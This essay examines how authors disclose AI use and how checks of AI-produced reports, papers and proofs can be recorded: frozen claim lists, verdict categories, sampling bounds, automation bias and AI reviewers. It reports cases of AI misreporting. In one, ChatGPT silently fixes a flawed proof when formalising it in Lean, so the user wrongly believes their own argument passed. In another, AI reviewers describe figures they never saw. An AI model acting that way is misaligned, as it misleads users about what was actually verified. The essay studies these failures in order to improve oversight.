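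Other researchers have compared declarations with AI detector results. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector on manuscripts submitted to the journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. It flagged 23% of the abstracts from 2024 but only 0.22% of those from before ChatGPT's release, so false alarms can explain very little of the increase. According to Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed using AI to prepare their manuscripts, although the publisher required disclosure.

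Some of the more dramatic figures are less reliable. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of the 195 *JAMA Network Open* articles flagged by an AI-text detector included a disclosure that AI was used for the writing. But the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before ChatGPT existed, and only 2.7% over the whole period, so a fair number of the 195 may be false alarms. It also missed 9 of the 15 articles that did include such a disclosure, perhaps because the AI wrote only a little of the text.

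He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found 76 disclosures in 75,172 papers published since 2023. They estimated that by early 2025, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. AI use grew about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one.

The ratio depends heavily on the detection method. One research team first estimated that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 showed signs of AI, then raised the estimate to 31% with a more sensitive method, as 王 (2026) reports in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, a Chinese news article. Detection errors alone cannot explain gaps this large. But neither that team nor He and Bu can distinguish AI-generated passages from AI-polished ones, and many journals exempt grammar checks from disclosure, so nobody knows how many authors who disclosed nothing broke a rule.

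Canada's Federal Court has received even fewer declarations. Since December 2023 it has required a signed declaration with any litigation document that contains AI-generated content. By November 2024 it had received two, in a year when it expected 24,000 cases, according to *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024). The court had promised in May that judges would not hold a declaration against anyone. The judges then made videos to explain the rule.

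The Federal Court requires a declaration even if a human has verified the AI's work. Sookman, in *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, sees no convincing reason for this when a person has properly checked the content. Justice Alan Diner explains in one of the videos that a declaration lets judges, their clerks and especially the opposing lawyers do their own checking. Sookman's objection holds only if readers can tell that the content was properly checked in the first place.

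### Why authors stay silent or vague

In an Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers, 74% were unclear about what to disclose about AI use (Heaton, 2026, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*). One respondent, unsure of the rules, tried to make any AI use "undetectable". Digital humanists whom Ma, Zhang and Wisnicki (2025) surveyed considered disclosure important but seldom practised it, and most wanted institutions to set the rules instead of leaving the decision to individuals.

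Fear is the other common reason. In the Oxford survey, 44% worried that disclosure would make others think less of their work. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that journals don't explain how they will evaluate a disclosure. Authors may suspect that a reviewer will mark down a fluent paper after learning that AI polished it, but if they don't use AI, clumsy English might count against them. Disclosing the use of AI for translation may also reveal that an author is not a native English speaker. Mohapatra and Pruthi therefore suggest hiding such disclosures from reviewers.

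Poor records also lead to vague statements. Only 36% of the researchers in the Oxford survey record their AI use as they work. The others have to reconstruct months of use from memory when they submit, and a general sentence may be the most they can honestly write. Yet 80% said they always cross-check AI output. People overstate their good habits in surveys, but if even half of those researchers do what they said, a lot of checking never appears in a disclosure.

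A general statement is also safer for its author than a specific one, because it is harder to prove false.

### What disclosure does to trust

The fear of being judged has some basis. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments in which more than 5,000 participants evaluated people or firms that did or did not disclose AI use. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Disclosure also reduced trust among participants with favourable attitudes to technology, though by a smaller amount.

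Gentler disclosures, such as a statement that a human had reviewed the AI's output, still lowered trust. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use, so staying silent is better only if nobody finds out.

Schilke and Reimann's later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, suggests why a bare mention of human review might not help. Participants read short descriptions of someone who did or did not disclose AI use. Disclosure made the person's way of working seem less typical, which made the person seem less committed to the job, then less authentic, and so less trustworthy. If people lose trust partly because they suspect a lack of effort, evidence of effort might restore some of it. A list of 40 citations with the date an analyst opened each source shows effort more clearly than "a human reviewed this". This is a guess, because Schilke and Reimann did not test such a list.

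Disclosure can increase trust. For *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues had participants rate research abstracts with different disclosures about who had written and edited them. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi's summary, participants rated abstracts described as human-written and AI-edited highest for clarity, and those described as fully AI-written lowest for quality and trust. Without a disclosure, participants speculated about where the text came from. With one, they no longer had to guess and trusted the abstract more.

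AI systems that review papers seem to make a similar distinction. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) describes a test in which they rated identical papers with different disclosures. They showed no evidence of penalising AI assistance such as help with writing. But every reviewer gave lower average ratings when the disclosure said AI had done all the work, and some also penalised the use of an AI research agent. In a simulation where one AI reviewer decided alone, these penalties raised the rejection rate among papers it had previously accepted to 8 to 18 percentage points above the rate expected from a repeat review.

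Labeling a news story "AI-generated" reduced trust by 7 to 14 percentage points whether the story was true or false, according to UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*, which describes two experiments with more than 4,000 participants. The label didn't make readers better at spotting false stories, which is worrying for anyone who wants disclosures to guide readers.

Suspicion can be useful if it leads readers to check. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* reports a small experiment (40 participants) on one-line and detailed disclosures in news articles. Only the detailed version reduced trust, even though it mentioned human editorial oversight. Readers checked sources more often with a one-line disclosure than with none, and most often with a detailed one. About two-thirds of participants still preferred detailed disclosures. Most of the others wanted one line with the option to see more, which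 would suit a verification record too long for most readers.

In *The disclosure dilemma*, Long (2025) tested how the timing of disclosure affected 1,500 readers of public health messages. Readers who were told about the AI use at the start found the message less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. Readers who learned of it afterwards trusted the source substantially less. A public body with one message to get across might be tempted to stay silent, but a consultancy that depends on repeat clients has more to lose if they find out later.

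None of these experiments compared a thorough human review with a careless one, so they can't show whether trust rises only when the review is thorough. A researcher could test this by giving readers reports with known errors, some with a record of specific checks and some with a generic assurance. If readers trusted both kinds of report equally, firms would have little commercial reason to do the more expensive checks.

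### Other costs, and the case for routine statements

Disclosure also takes time. Heaton reports that in the Oxford survey, the researchers who had gained the most from AI were also the most worried about the administrative burden of disclosing it. Early-career researchers were more likely to be in this group. A demanding disclosure rule would therefore be hardest on the people who use AI most, though their disclosures would also be the most informative.

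For a consultancy, a detailed record might also be a legal risk. If the client of the market report launched the product, lost money and sued, its lawyers could in many countries demand the verification record, in which the analyst admitted not knowing whether the trade association's figures include imports. Without the record, it would be harder to prove that the firm had known about this gap. But the record would also show that a second analyst opened the yearbook and corrected the sales figure, which is good evidence of care. Whether the record helped or hurt the firm would probably depend on whether the firm had told the client about the gap before the launch. Mohapatra and Pruthi see disclosure as protecting researchers, because it is evidence of what they did if a detector later wrongly flags their paper.

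Many participants in the first round of Weaver and colleagues' consultation wanted disclosure statements to be compulsory for every author. When every paper has a statement, including one no longer singles out the author, and a standard sentence takes little time to write. Weaver and colleagues suggest that compulsory statements could encourage honest reporting and help change the culture, at least for a while.

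The evidence on AI disclosure is mixed. ICLR encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI use, which is ordinary in their field, and 64% of submissions had a statement. Structured forms may also help. In a study with 31 authors, *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) reports that such a form led to fuller statements without making authors less comfortable about disclosing.

The JAMA Network already requires every author to state whether they used AI, and very few say they did. Schilke and Reimann found in experiments that disclosing AI use reduced trust whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, according to a notice from the journal that published them (*New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, OBHDP, 2025). They ran the experiments while disclosure was still unusual, so the loss of trust may shrink as disclosure becomes routine. Routine statements are easy to copy, as the 95 ICLR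 submissions show.

A verification record could avoid much of the stigma if it covered claims whether a person or an AI drafted them, as Florida's certificate does for citations. The market report's record would then show that an analyst had compared claim 112 with the yearbook, and the client would have no reason to read that entry as an admission of AI use.

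## What was checked: claims, coverage and sampling

The consultancy needs a list of the claims in its market report before it can record checks claim by claim. Without one, nobody can test a statement such as "we reviewed all content". If the client later finds a wrong figure, the statement may still be true, because an analyst could have read the figure and found it plausible. An analyst who did check everything would also have no record to show it.

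Mathematics has long had the same problem. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) points out that readers of a paper generally assume its authors checked the proof, but don't learn which steps they checked or how.

With a numbered list, "all" means 200 claims. The list has to exist before the checking starts, because an analyst who checks 40 claims first will tend to list only those, and can then report having checked 40 out of 40.

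Writing the list takes judgement. "Sales rose 14% last year because two rivals left the market" contains at least three claims: the rise, the departures and the cause. The cause is the hardest to check and so the most tempting to leave out. An analyst could also raise the coverage by splitting one easily checked table into 50 claims. Fixing the list in advance doesn't prevent such tricks, but it lets a second person count the claims on a page of the report and compare them with the list.

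### Claim, artefact and verdict

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) proposes checking AI-produced research, with mass-produced mathematics in mind, by starting from such a list. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-generated manuscripts at once, more than human referees could read in a reasonable time. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Four days later, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), nobody had confirmed that the formal versions of the problems matched the originals.

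Eigner and colleagues distinguish three things that people easily confuse. The *claim* is what the author states. The *artefact* is what a tool runs, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation. The *verdict* is what the tool reports, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05". A well-tested tool makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable. No tool can guarantee that the artefact matches the claim, because somebody, now often an AI, has to translate the author's words into something the tool can run.

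Suppose the market report claims that a 10% price rise cuts sales by 8%, but the regression script covers only online shops. The statistics package will correctly compute the effect for those shops, but the claim isn't limited to them. The same problem can arise without software. For claim 112, the analyst compares "sales rose 14%" with one row of the yearbook, and if that row leaves out imports, a matching number would do little to support the claim.

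### A proof of something slightly different

The best evidence for this gap comes from Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with an incorrect proof. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT fixed the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted. A user who saw only the acceptance would have concluded that their own argument was sound.

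Something similar happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. The company published a paper and a Lean version. One estimate in the paper needs four more derivatives of the input than it controls in the output. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs five more. A bound involving the pressure and the argument for it also differ.

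Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code proves the theorem but not every lemma in the paper. They do not say that the paper is wrong. The gap matters mainly to someone who wants to build on one of the lemmas, rather than just know whether the theorem is true. Eigner and colleagues therefore ask authors to decide whether a check must match only their statement or also their argument.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no translation program can close the gap for every text. Their example is a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which some polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then r doesn't exist and the statement refers to nothing. A careless translation would still compile, because Lean's function for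 the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty.

A faithful translator would therefore have to know whether n exists. Polynomial equations can encode the behaviour of any computer program, so this question can be as hard as asking whether a given program runs forever on at least one input. Bastounis and colleagues show that no algorithm can always answer the question for equations with nine or more unknowns, even with a device that solved the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of deciding whether a program stops on a given input.

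The theorem concerns the worst case, definitions that someone could deliberately make hard. It rules out a translator that is right about every text, but it doesn't make ordinary claims difficult to compare with their sources. A translator could also flag the assumption that n exists without deciding whether it does. A much simpler example in the same paper is more useful to a consultancy. If an AI misreads "there are infinitely many odd numbers" as "there are infinitely many prime numbers", the result is still true and Lean accepts it, so Lean's verdict doesn't show whether the right claim was checked.

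### Freezing the list and reading back the checks

In Eigner and colleagues' framework, a human first states the claims and the criteria for accepting them. The list is frozen before any tool runs, so nobody can swap a hard claim for an easier one. Each tool gets its own formulation of each claim, written from the frozen wording and never from another tool's code. Otherwise one misreading would spread to all the tools, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

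Next, the AI describes each artefact literally in an ordinary sentence and compares that sentence with the claim. The paper's example is "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only", which clearly doesn't describe a general proof. For the regression, the sentence might be "the script estimates the effect of price on units sold online". An analyst could write that in a minute, and the client could see the problem without reading code.

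The sentence is itself a translation, though, and can be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues describe a Meta project that translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean and relied mainly on other AIs to check the meaning. For one book, the project reported formalising 56% of the target statements. Jack McCarthy examined these formalised statements and could not find one without a fatal error. Eigner and colleagues treat the read-back only as a signal.

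An auditor, who may be an AI, then receives the frozen claims, the source and the finished artefacts, but not their builder's reasoning. The auditor extracts the claims from the source again, works out which artefact checks which claim, and compares the result with the original map. This is the most valuable step for getting an accurate coverage figure, because it can expose claims missing from the list. The auditor also changes one number or assumption at a time and reruns the check. A check that still passes when "14%" in the claim is changed to "24%" does not use that number.

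Each claim then receives one of five verdicts. The examples below are invented.

| Verdict | Meaning | Possible case in the market report |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The checks found no difference from the claim | The yearbook gives the same growth for the same product and year |
| Proof-changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument | A different statistical model gives the same price effect |
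| Statement-changed | The artefact establishes something else | The script covers online shops; the report claims all shops |
| Undecided | Nobody can establish whether the artefact matches the claim | "The market" could mean one country or the whole region |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed, and the auditor lists the gaps | The yearbook has no figure for that year |

If several verdicts fit, the worst applies. Eigner and colleagues rank "statement-changed" below even "not proven", which seems right because readers know to be careful with a claim that nobody could confirm, but will assume that a check of the wrong claim settles the original one.

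The human makes decisions at four points. The human first states the claims, then reviews how the tools interpreted any ambiguous wording. After the audit, the human decides whether to retry each mismatch, accept it with a label, openly amend the claim, or stop. At the end, the human accepts or rejects the verdicts and confirms the doubtful entries in a report on who contributed what.

Eigner and colleagues tried part of this on 21 October 2026 with two claims and three tools: Wolfram Language, MATLAB and Lean. One claim was that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. All three tools confirmed it, but the read-back showed that MATLAB's proof depended on a step that appeared only in a code comment. The other claim was that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The software split this claim in two because 0.37 could be exact or rounded, and only the author can say which they meant.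 The true maximum is 1/e, about 0.368, so Wolfram Language and Lean refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. MATLAB could not settle either reading.

The machinery worked on two easy claims in a run that took about a minute and a half of tool time and stopped before the audit. The same AI wrote the read-backs and the formulations for all three tools, so it could have repeated one misreading in all three. Eigner and colleagues have not measured how many mismatches their method finds or how much human time it takes. The frozen list and the read-back sentence take so little effort that the argument alone is enough reason to adopt them, but the full procedure needs a proper test.

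### What a clean sample shows

Few clients will pay for a check of all 200 claims, so the analyst will probably check a sample. Suppose five of the 200 are false and the analyst picks 20 at random. The sample misses all five only if each of them lies among the 180 claims left out:

180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 × 176/196 ≈ 0.59

The analyst therefore has about a 41% chance of finding at least one false claim. To raise that to 95%, the analyst would have to check 90 of the 200 claims. These figures also assume that the analyst recognises every false claim in the sample. If the analyst recognises only 60% of them, the 41% chance falls to about 27%.

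*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses the same formula to calculate how much a reader should trust a document that passes. Suppose the client initially thinks the market report is equally likely to have no false claims or exactly five. If a random sample of 20 claims contains no false ones, the probability that the report has none rises from 50% to only 63%.

Longer documents make this worse. Bańka and Chudziak took documents with two false claims and checked five claims in each. When the documents had 10 claims, 22% passed. When they had 80, 88% passed, so a pass was hardly any evidence that a document had no false claims. An AI model can add 70 true but trivial claims to a report in seconds, so a consultancy could make its report more likely to pass by padding it. The number of checks has to grow roughly in line with the document's length to keep a pass equally informative.

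The experiments matched the formula closely, as expected, because they used claims drawn at random from fact-checking datasets and treated the datasets' labels as a perfect checker. In real reports, errors may cluster and checkers can miss some of them.

Even a client who has no idea how many claims are false can use a random sample to set an upper limit on the error rate. If n sampled claims show no error, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound. This is because, if a share p of all the claims is false, the chance that n randomly chosen claims are all true is about (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A higher error rate would have produced a sample with no errors less than one time in 20.

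For 20 clean claims, the bound is 15%, or 30 false claims in the report. The rule slightly overstates the bound here because the sample is small and the report is finite. An exact calculation gives 26, so a report that passes its check could still contain many false claims. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule when a trial with a sample of more than 30 has found no cases of a side effect. It also advises reviewers to consider how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects.

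### Size, draw and result

The record has to state how many claims were checked, because "we spot-checked the report and found no problems" could describe five claims or 100. If five claims were checked and none had errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 45%. If 100 were checked and none had errors, it is about 3%.

It also has to give the errors the analyst found, including those since corrected. If three of the 20 sampled claims were wrong, fixing them improves the report slightly, but the other 180 claims probably contain about 27 more errors. Financial auditors routinely make this kind of projection. *AS 2315*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates company auditors in the US, gives an example in which an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items, finds overstatements of $3,000, and projects a total of $60,000.

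How the analyst drew the sample matters because an analyst who dislikes the first sample can draw another. If the report has five false claims, a random sample of 20 will miss all of them 59% of the time. An analyst who draws two samples will have at least one with no false claims 83% of the time. Recording the draw before checking anything guards against this. The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, gives the example of starting with invoice number 452 and selecting every 40th invoice. Anyone with the sales journal can reconstruct that sample.

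The same standard has a good general test for a record. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job must be able to understand from it what the auditors did, when they did it, how much they did, and with what results. If the documents don't meet this test, an oral explanation alone is not enough to prove that the work took place.

### Random samples and risky claims

An experienced analyst may object that picking claims at random wastes time, since some claims are much more likely to be wrong. Someone looking for errors should usually start with those claims. If four of the five false claims are among the 40 citations, checking 20 random citations has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim, compared with 41% for 20 random claims from the whole report.

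But the analyst then learns nothing about the other 160 claims. If the analyst picks the 20 most suspicious citations, the result doesn't give an error rate even for citations, though finding no errors is reassuring if the analyst's suspicions are good. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* states that results from items an auditor selects for a particular characteristic "cannot be projected to the entire population". Suspicions can also be wrong. Deloitte's disclosure mentioned code analysis, but a reader who looked for the errors there would have looked in the wrong place.

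Auditors combine the two methods, examining every item where they cannot accept the risk of a sample missing something and sampling from the rest. For the market report, the analyst might check all 30 claims that the launch decision depends on, then 20 chosen at random from the other 170. The record should report the two groups separately, because a clean sample supports an upper bound on errors only for the 170 claims it was drawn from.

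Checking the important claims in full also addresses a weakness of coverage as a measure. Tian and Narayanan argue that the weakest indispensable step determines how far anyone can rely on a mathematical result. Similarly, the consultancy could check 199 of the 200 claims and still give bad advice if the unchecked one is the price effect its recommendation depends on.

Neither method finds what the report omits. The PCAOB notes that auditors cannot discover missing entries by sampling the recorded ones. If the AI left out a competitor that is about to enter the market, the omission would not make any claim on the list false. The analyst would have to start from another source, such as a trade directory, and check whether the companies listed there appear in the report.

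### The unchecked remainder

Readers can judge coverage only if the record includes the claims that nobody checked. It should also give the reasons, because they affect what a client can do next. Of 160 unchecked claims, for example, 140 might not have been selected for checking, 12 might cite sources behind a paywall, and eight might be forecasts that no source can confirm yet. The client could pay for checks on the 140, buy access to the sources for the 12, and decide how much to rely on the eight.

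Claims that the analyst selected but could not check need particular care. If two of 20 sampled sources are unavailable, replacing them with two that are easy to open could hide invented sources, because nobody can open a source that an AI model made up. The PCAOB requires auditors to consider whether their conclusion would change if the items they could not examine were wrong. If it would, they should look for other evidence. In this example, counting both unavailable sources as errors would suggest about 20 errors in the whole report. Eigner and colleagues log an unchecked claim as a "major" deviation, as serious as a difference in a quantity.

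Authors may not volunteer any of this, because admitting that claims went unchecked could embarrass them, lose them a client or help the other side in a lawsuit. Tian and Narayanan's proposal has this problem. They want authors to report how thoroughly somebody checked the reasoning, on a scale that starts at "no analytical verification", but they would also bar theorems at that level from publication except in exceptional circumstances. An author who honestly reported the lowest level would usually be unable to publish the theorem, and so has a strong reason to report the next level up.

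A frozen list weakens the objection, because the analyst doesn't have to volunteer what went unchecked. Every claim starts as "unchecked", and the analyst changes the entry only after doing a check. To hide an unchecked claim, the analyst would have to invent a check or drop the claim from the list, which anyone could notice by comparing the list with the report.

That works only if somebody compares them. Auditors must keep information that contradicts their conclusions on significant matters, and inspectors may read their files. Eigner and colleagues suggest that journals could ask for the frozen claims and the record of decisions with the statement of AI use, but they have not tested whether authors would supply them honestly. A consultancy has no inspector, so its client would have to require the list in the contract and spend an hour counting the claims.

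## How it was checked: kinds of check and how many errors each finds

Counting claims shows the client how much of the market report somebody checked, but not how many errors those checks could have caught. Claim 112 adds the same amount to coverage whether an analyst checks it by opening the yearbook or by reading the sentence and deciding that 14% sounds about right.

A short formula brings in the difference:

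errors left = E × (1 − c × d)

E is the number of errors before checking, c is the coverage and d is the detection rate. Suppose the report has 10 errors and the analyst checks half of the claims. About five of the errors will be in the checked claims, and at a detection rate of 60% the analyst will find about three of them. About seven remain, because 10 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 7.

The client doesn't know E, but can estimate it from the number of errors the analyst found, which should be about E × c × d. With c at 0.5 and d at 0.6, three corrected errors suggest that the draft had 10. If d was really 0.3, the same three corrections suggest that it had 20 and that 17 remain. A record that gives only the coverage and the corrections would be the same in both cases.

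The formula assumes that corrections are right, which Deloitte's replacement citations may not have been. It also assumes that errors are as common among the checked claims as among the rest, but a good analyst will try to check the riskiest claims. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which covers data that software collects from scientific papers, shows how much this can matter. In an artificial dataset where 15% of the records were wrong, reviewing the 10% that looked most suspicious would find 64% of the errors, compared with 10% for a random tenth. For a targeted check, c should be the share of all errors that are in the checked claims, which the analyst can only guess.

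### Reading for plausibility

The cheapest check is to read the output and see whether anything looks wrong. Biro and colleagues tested it in 2025 with 20 primary-care doctors, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. Each doctor reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, edited them as needed and "sent" them in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

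- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on Covid vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, so the detection rate was about one-third. At least 13 of the doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Every doctor saw every draft, so coverage was 100%, but the formula still leaves 2.7 of the four errors in place. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

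Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the doctors less vigilant. If so, d isn't fixed for a given kind of check. It would fall as AI models improve and make fewer errors, which would offset some of the benefit of the improvement.

All the doctors reviewed AI drafts, so the study can't show whether they would have caught more errors in a colleague's draft. Reading also misses many errors in human work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and that training helped little.

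People are much better at finding errors when they already know what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone correcting dictation can often compare the note with a recording or a fresh memory, which probably explains much of the improvement. The paper also warns that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

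### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it. Poor proofreading leaves the AI's errors uncorrected, but automation bias can also lead people to give wrong answers to questions they would have got right without the AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

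| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Another simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that training protected radiologists, with an odds ratio of 0.09. But its sample was small, and its cases were written descriptions instead of images.

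Dratsch compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of each gap could be the help that people got from the right ones. The harm is clearer in a study of 223 health professionals, where wrong AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy to significantly below its baseline, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education.

People who have been taught about AI can still be misled by its errors. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a summary of a talk at KAUST, a Saudi university, reports a randomised trial with doctors who had been through AI training. When a language model gave them a confident wrong diagnosis, their accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than that of unassisted doctors. The abstract of a preprint that appears to describe the same trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning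 Among AI-Trained Physicians*, instead says the comparison group received error-free AI advice. If that is correct, some of the 14-point gap comes from good advice helping the comparison group.

Explanations are not a dependable remedy either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the reasons for an AI's decision sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. In the market report, that output would be the price effect, which the client's decision depends on most. Gautam and Choi (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, had 15 researchers think aloud while they explored literature with AI tools, and found that the tools' uniformly confident wording hid which outputs most needed scrutiny.

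An easy precaution is to give the second analyst the yearbook and the question "How much did sales grow last year?" before showing them the draft. If the analyst writes down 11% first, the 14% in the draft can't influence their reading. The record should state that the analyst answered before seeing the draft, because "compared with the source" could describe either order.

### Checks against something outside the text

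Most of the stronger checks compare the claim with something other than the AI's wording. The table lists the main kinds and includes reading the AI's output for comparison.

| Kind of check | What it can find | What it misses | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading for plausibility | Contradictions, absurd figures | Plausible errors, omissions | A sign-off, perhaps some edits |
| Opening the cited source | Invented sources, misquotations, wrong figures | Errors in the source, better sources that disagree | A copy of the passage |
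| Recomputing | Arithmetic slips, wrong units | Wrong inputs | The inputs and the new calculation |
| Re-running code | Results that the code doesn't produce | A wrong method | Versions of code and data, the output |
| Testing on held-out data | A model that fits its own data by luck | Faults common to both sets of data | The split, its date, the score |
| Formal proof | Gaps in the reasoning | A formal statement that differs from the claim | The proof file and software version |
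| A second person | Errors the first person overlooked | Errors that fool both people | A name and separate notes |
| A second AI | Many wrong formulas, numbers and citations | Many omissions, errors that fool both models | The model, its instructions and every flag |

When a checker opens a source, the record should distinguish "source found" from "passage read, and it supports the sentence". A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described legal AI tools that often cite real cases for principles the cases don't contain. Asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, a tool might describe a split among the courts and cite a case that doesn't mention one.

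Re-running code has a similar limit, because a wrong method gives the same wrong answer twice. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) compared statistical analyses by ChatGPT Codex 5.2 with analyses by people. The task involved weighting methods that estimate a treatment's effect when people weren't assigned to it at random. The model's code repeatedly implemented these methods incorrectly. One measure of error had a standard deviation of 0.029 among the human submissions, compared with billions among the model's, or 709 without the two largest outliers.

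An error in the billions is easy to notice. But if the same coding mistake had changed the market report's price effect from 8% to 11%, re-running the script would have given 11% every time. To catch that error, someone has to write the analysis independently or run the script on made-up data with a known answer.

With held-out data, the analyst fits the regression to, for example, the sales from 2022 to 2024, then tests how well it predicts 2025. A model that fits only the quirks of the earlier years will do badly. But a script that covers only online shops can still pass if the 2025 data have the same gap. The analyst could also try 20 models and keep the one that does best on 2025, which turns the test data into training data. A record of this check therefore needs the number of models tried as well as the score.

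Formal proof has the highest detection rate of all, at least for errors in reasoning from the stated assumptions, though the formal statement may differ from the author's claim. Tian and Narayanan propose grading the reasoning and the computation in a mathematical paper separately:

| Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|
| A-0: nobody has completely checked it | N-0: the proof doesn't depend on any |
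| A-1: the authors or collaborators checked it all | N-1: ordinary numerical evidence |
| A-2: an independent expert checked it | N-2: a rigorous certificate, such as exact arithmetic |
| A-3: a proof assistant checked it | N-3: someone independently replayed the certificate, or software verified it |

The split would be useful outside mathematics, because it stops a strong check of the numbers from hiding a weak check of the argument. A second analyst might reproduce the regression exactly while nobody examines whether price caused the change in sales. But the grades only rank checks by strictness, so a reader can't tell from them how many more errors an A-2 check finds than an A-1.

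### AI as the checker

AI models can now cheaply find a large share of the errors in a paper. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems between March and June 2026. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors for about 30 cents a paper. The worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Stronger models have come out since.

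The number of errors a check finds depends on the procedure as well as the model. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of them when it reviewed each paper from a single prompt, and 71.6% when it was used in a system that checks one passage at a time against a running summary of the paper. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), one pass of Gemini 3.1 Pro found just over half of 29 known errors in mathematics and computer science papers, while Google's multi-step tool found 89.7%.

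*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports far lower detection rates for two older open models tested on 145 planted errors. They found 12.1% when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to cross-check numbers, tables and figures. Half of the reviews they wrote without access to the figures described the figures anyway. "An AI model reviewed the report" could therefore describe a check that finds one error in eight or one that finds nearly nine in ten.

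Detection also varies with the type of error. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) altered citations in excerpts from American legal briefs, added some AI-written case summaries, and had models check the citations with search tools. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the false citations overall, including 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated rulings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Some page numbers weren't available in the sources the model could search, so a subscription to a legal database might raise the detection rate more than a better model would.

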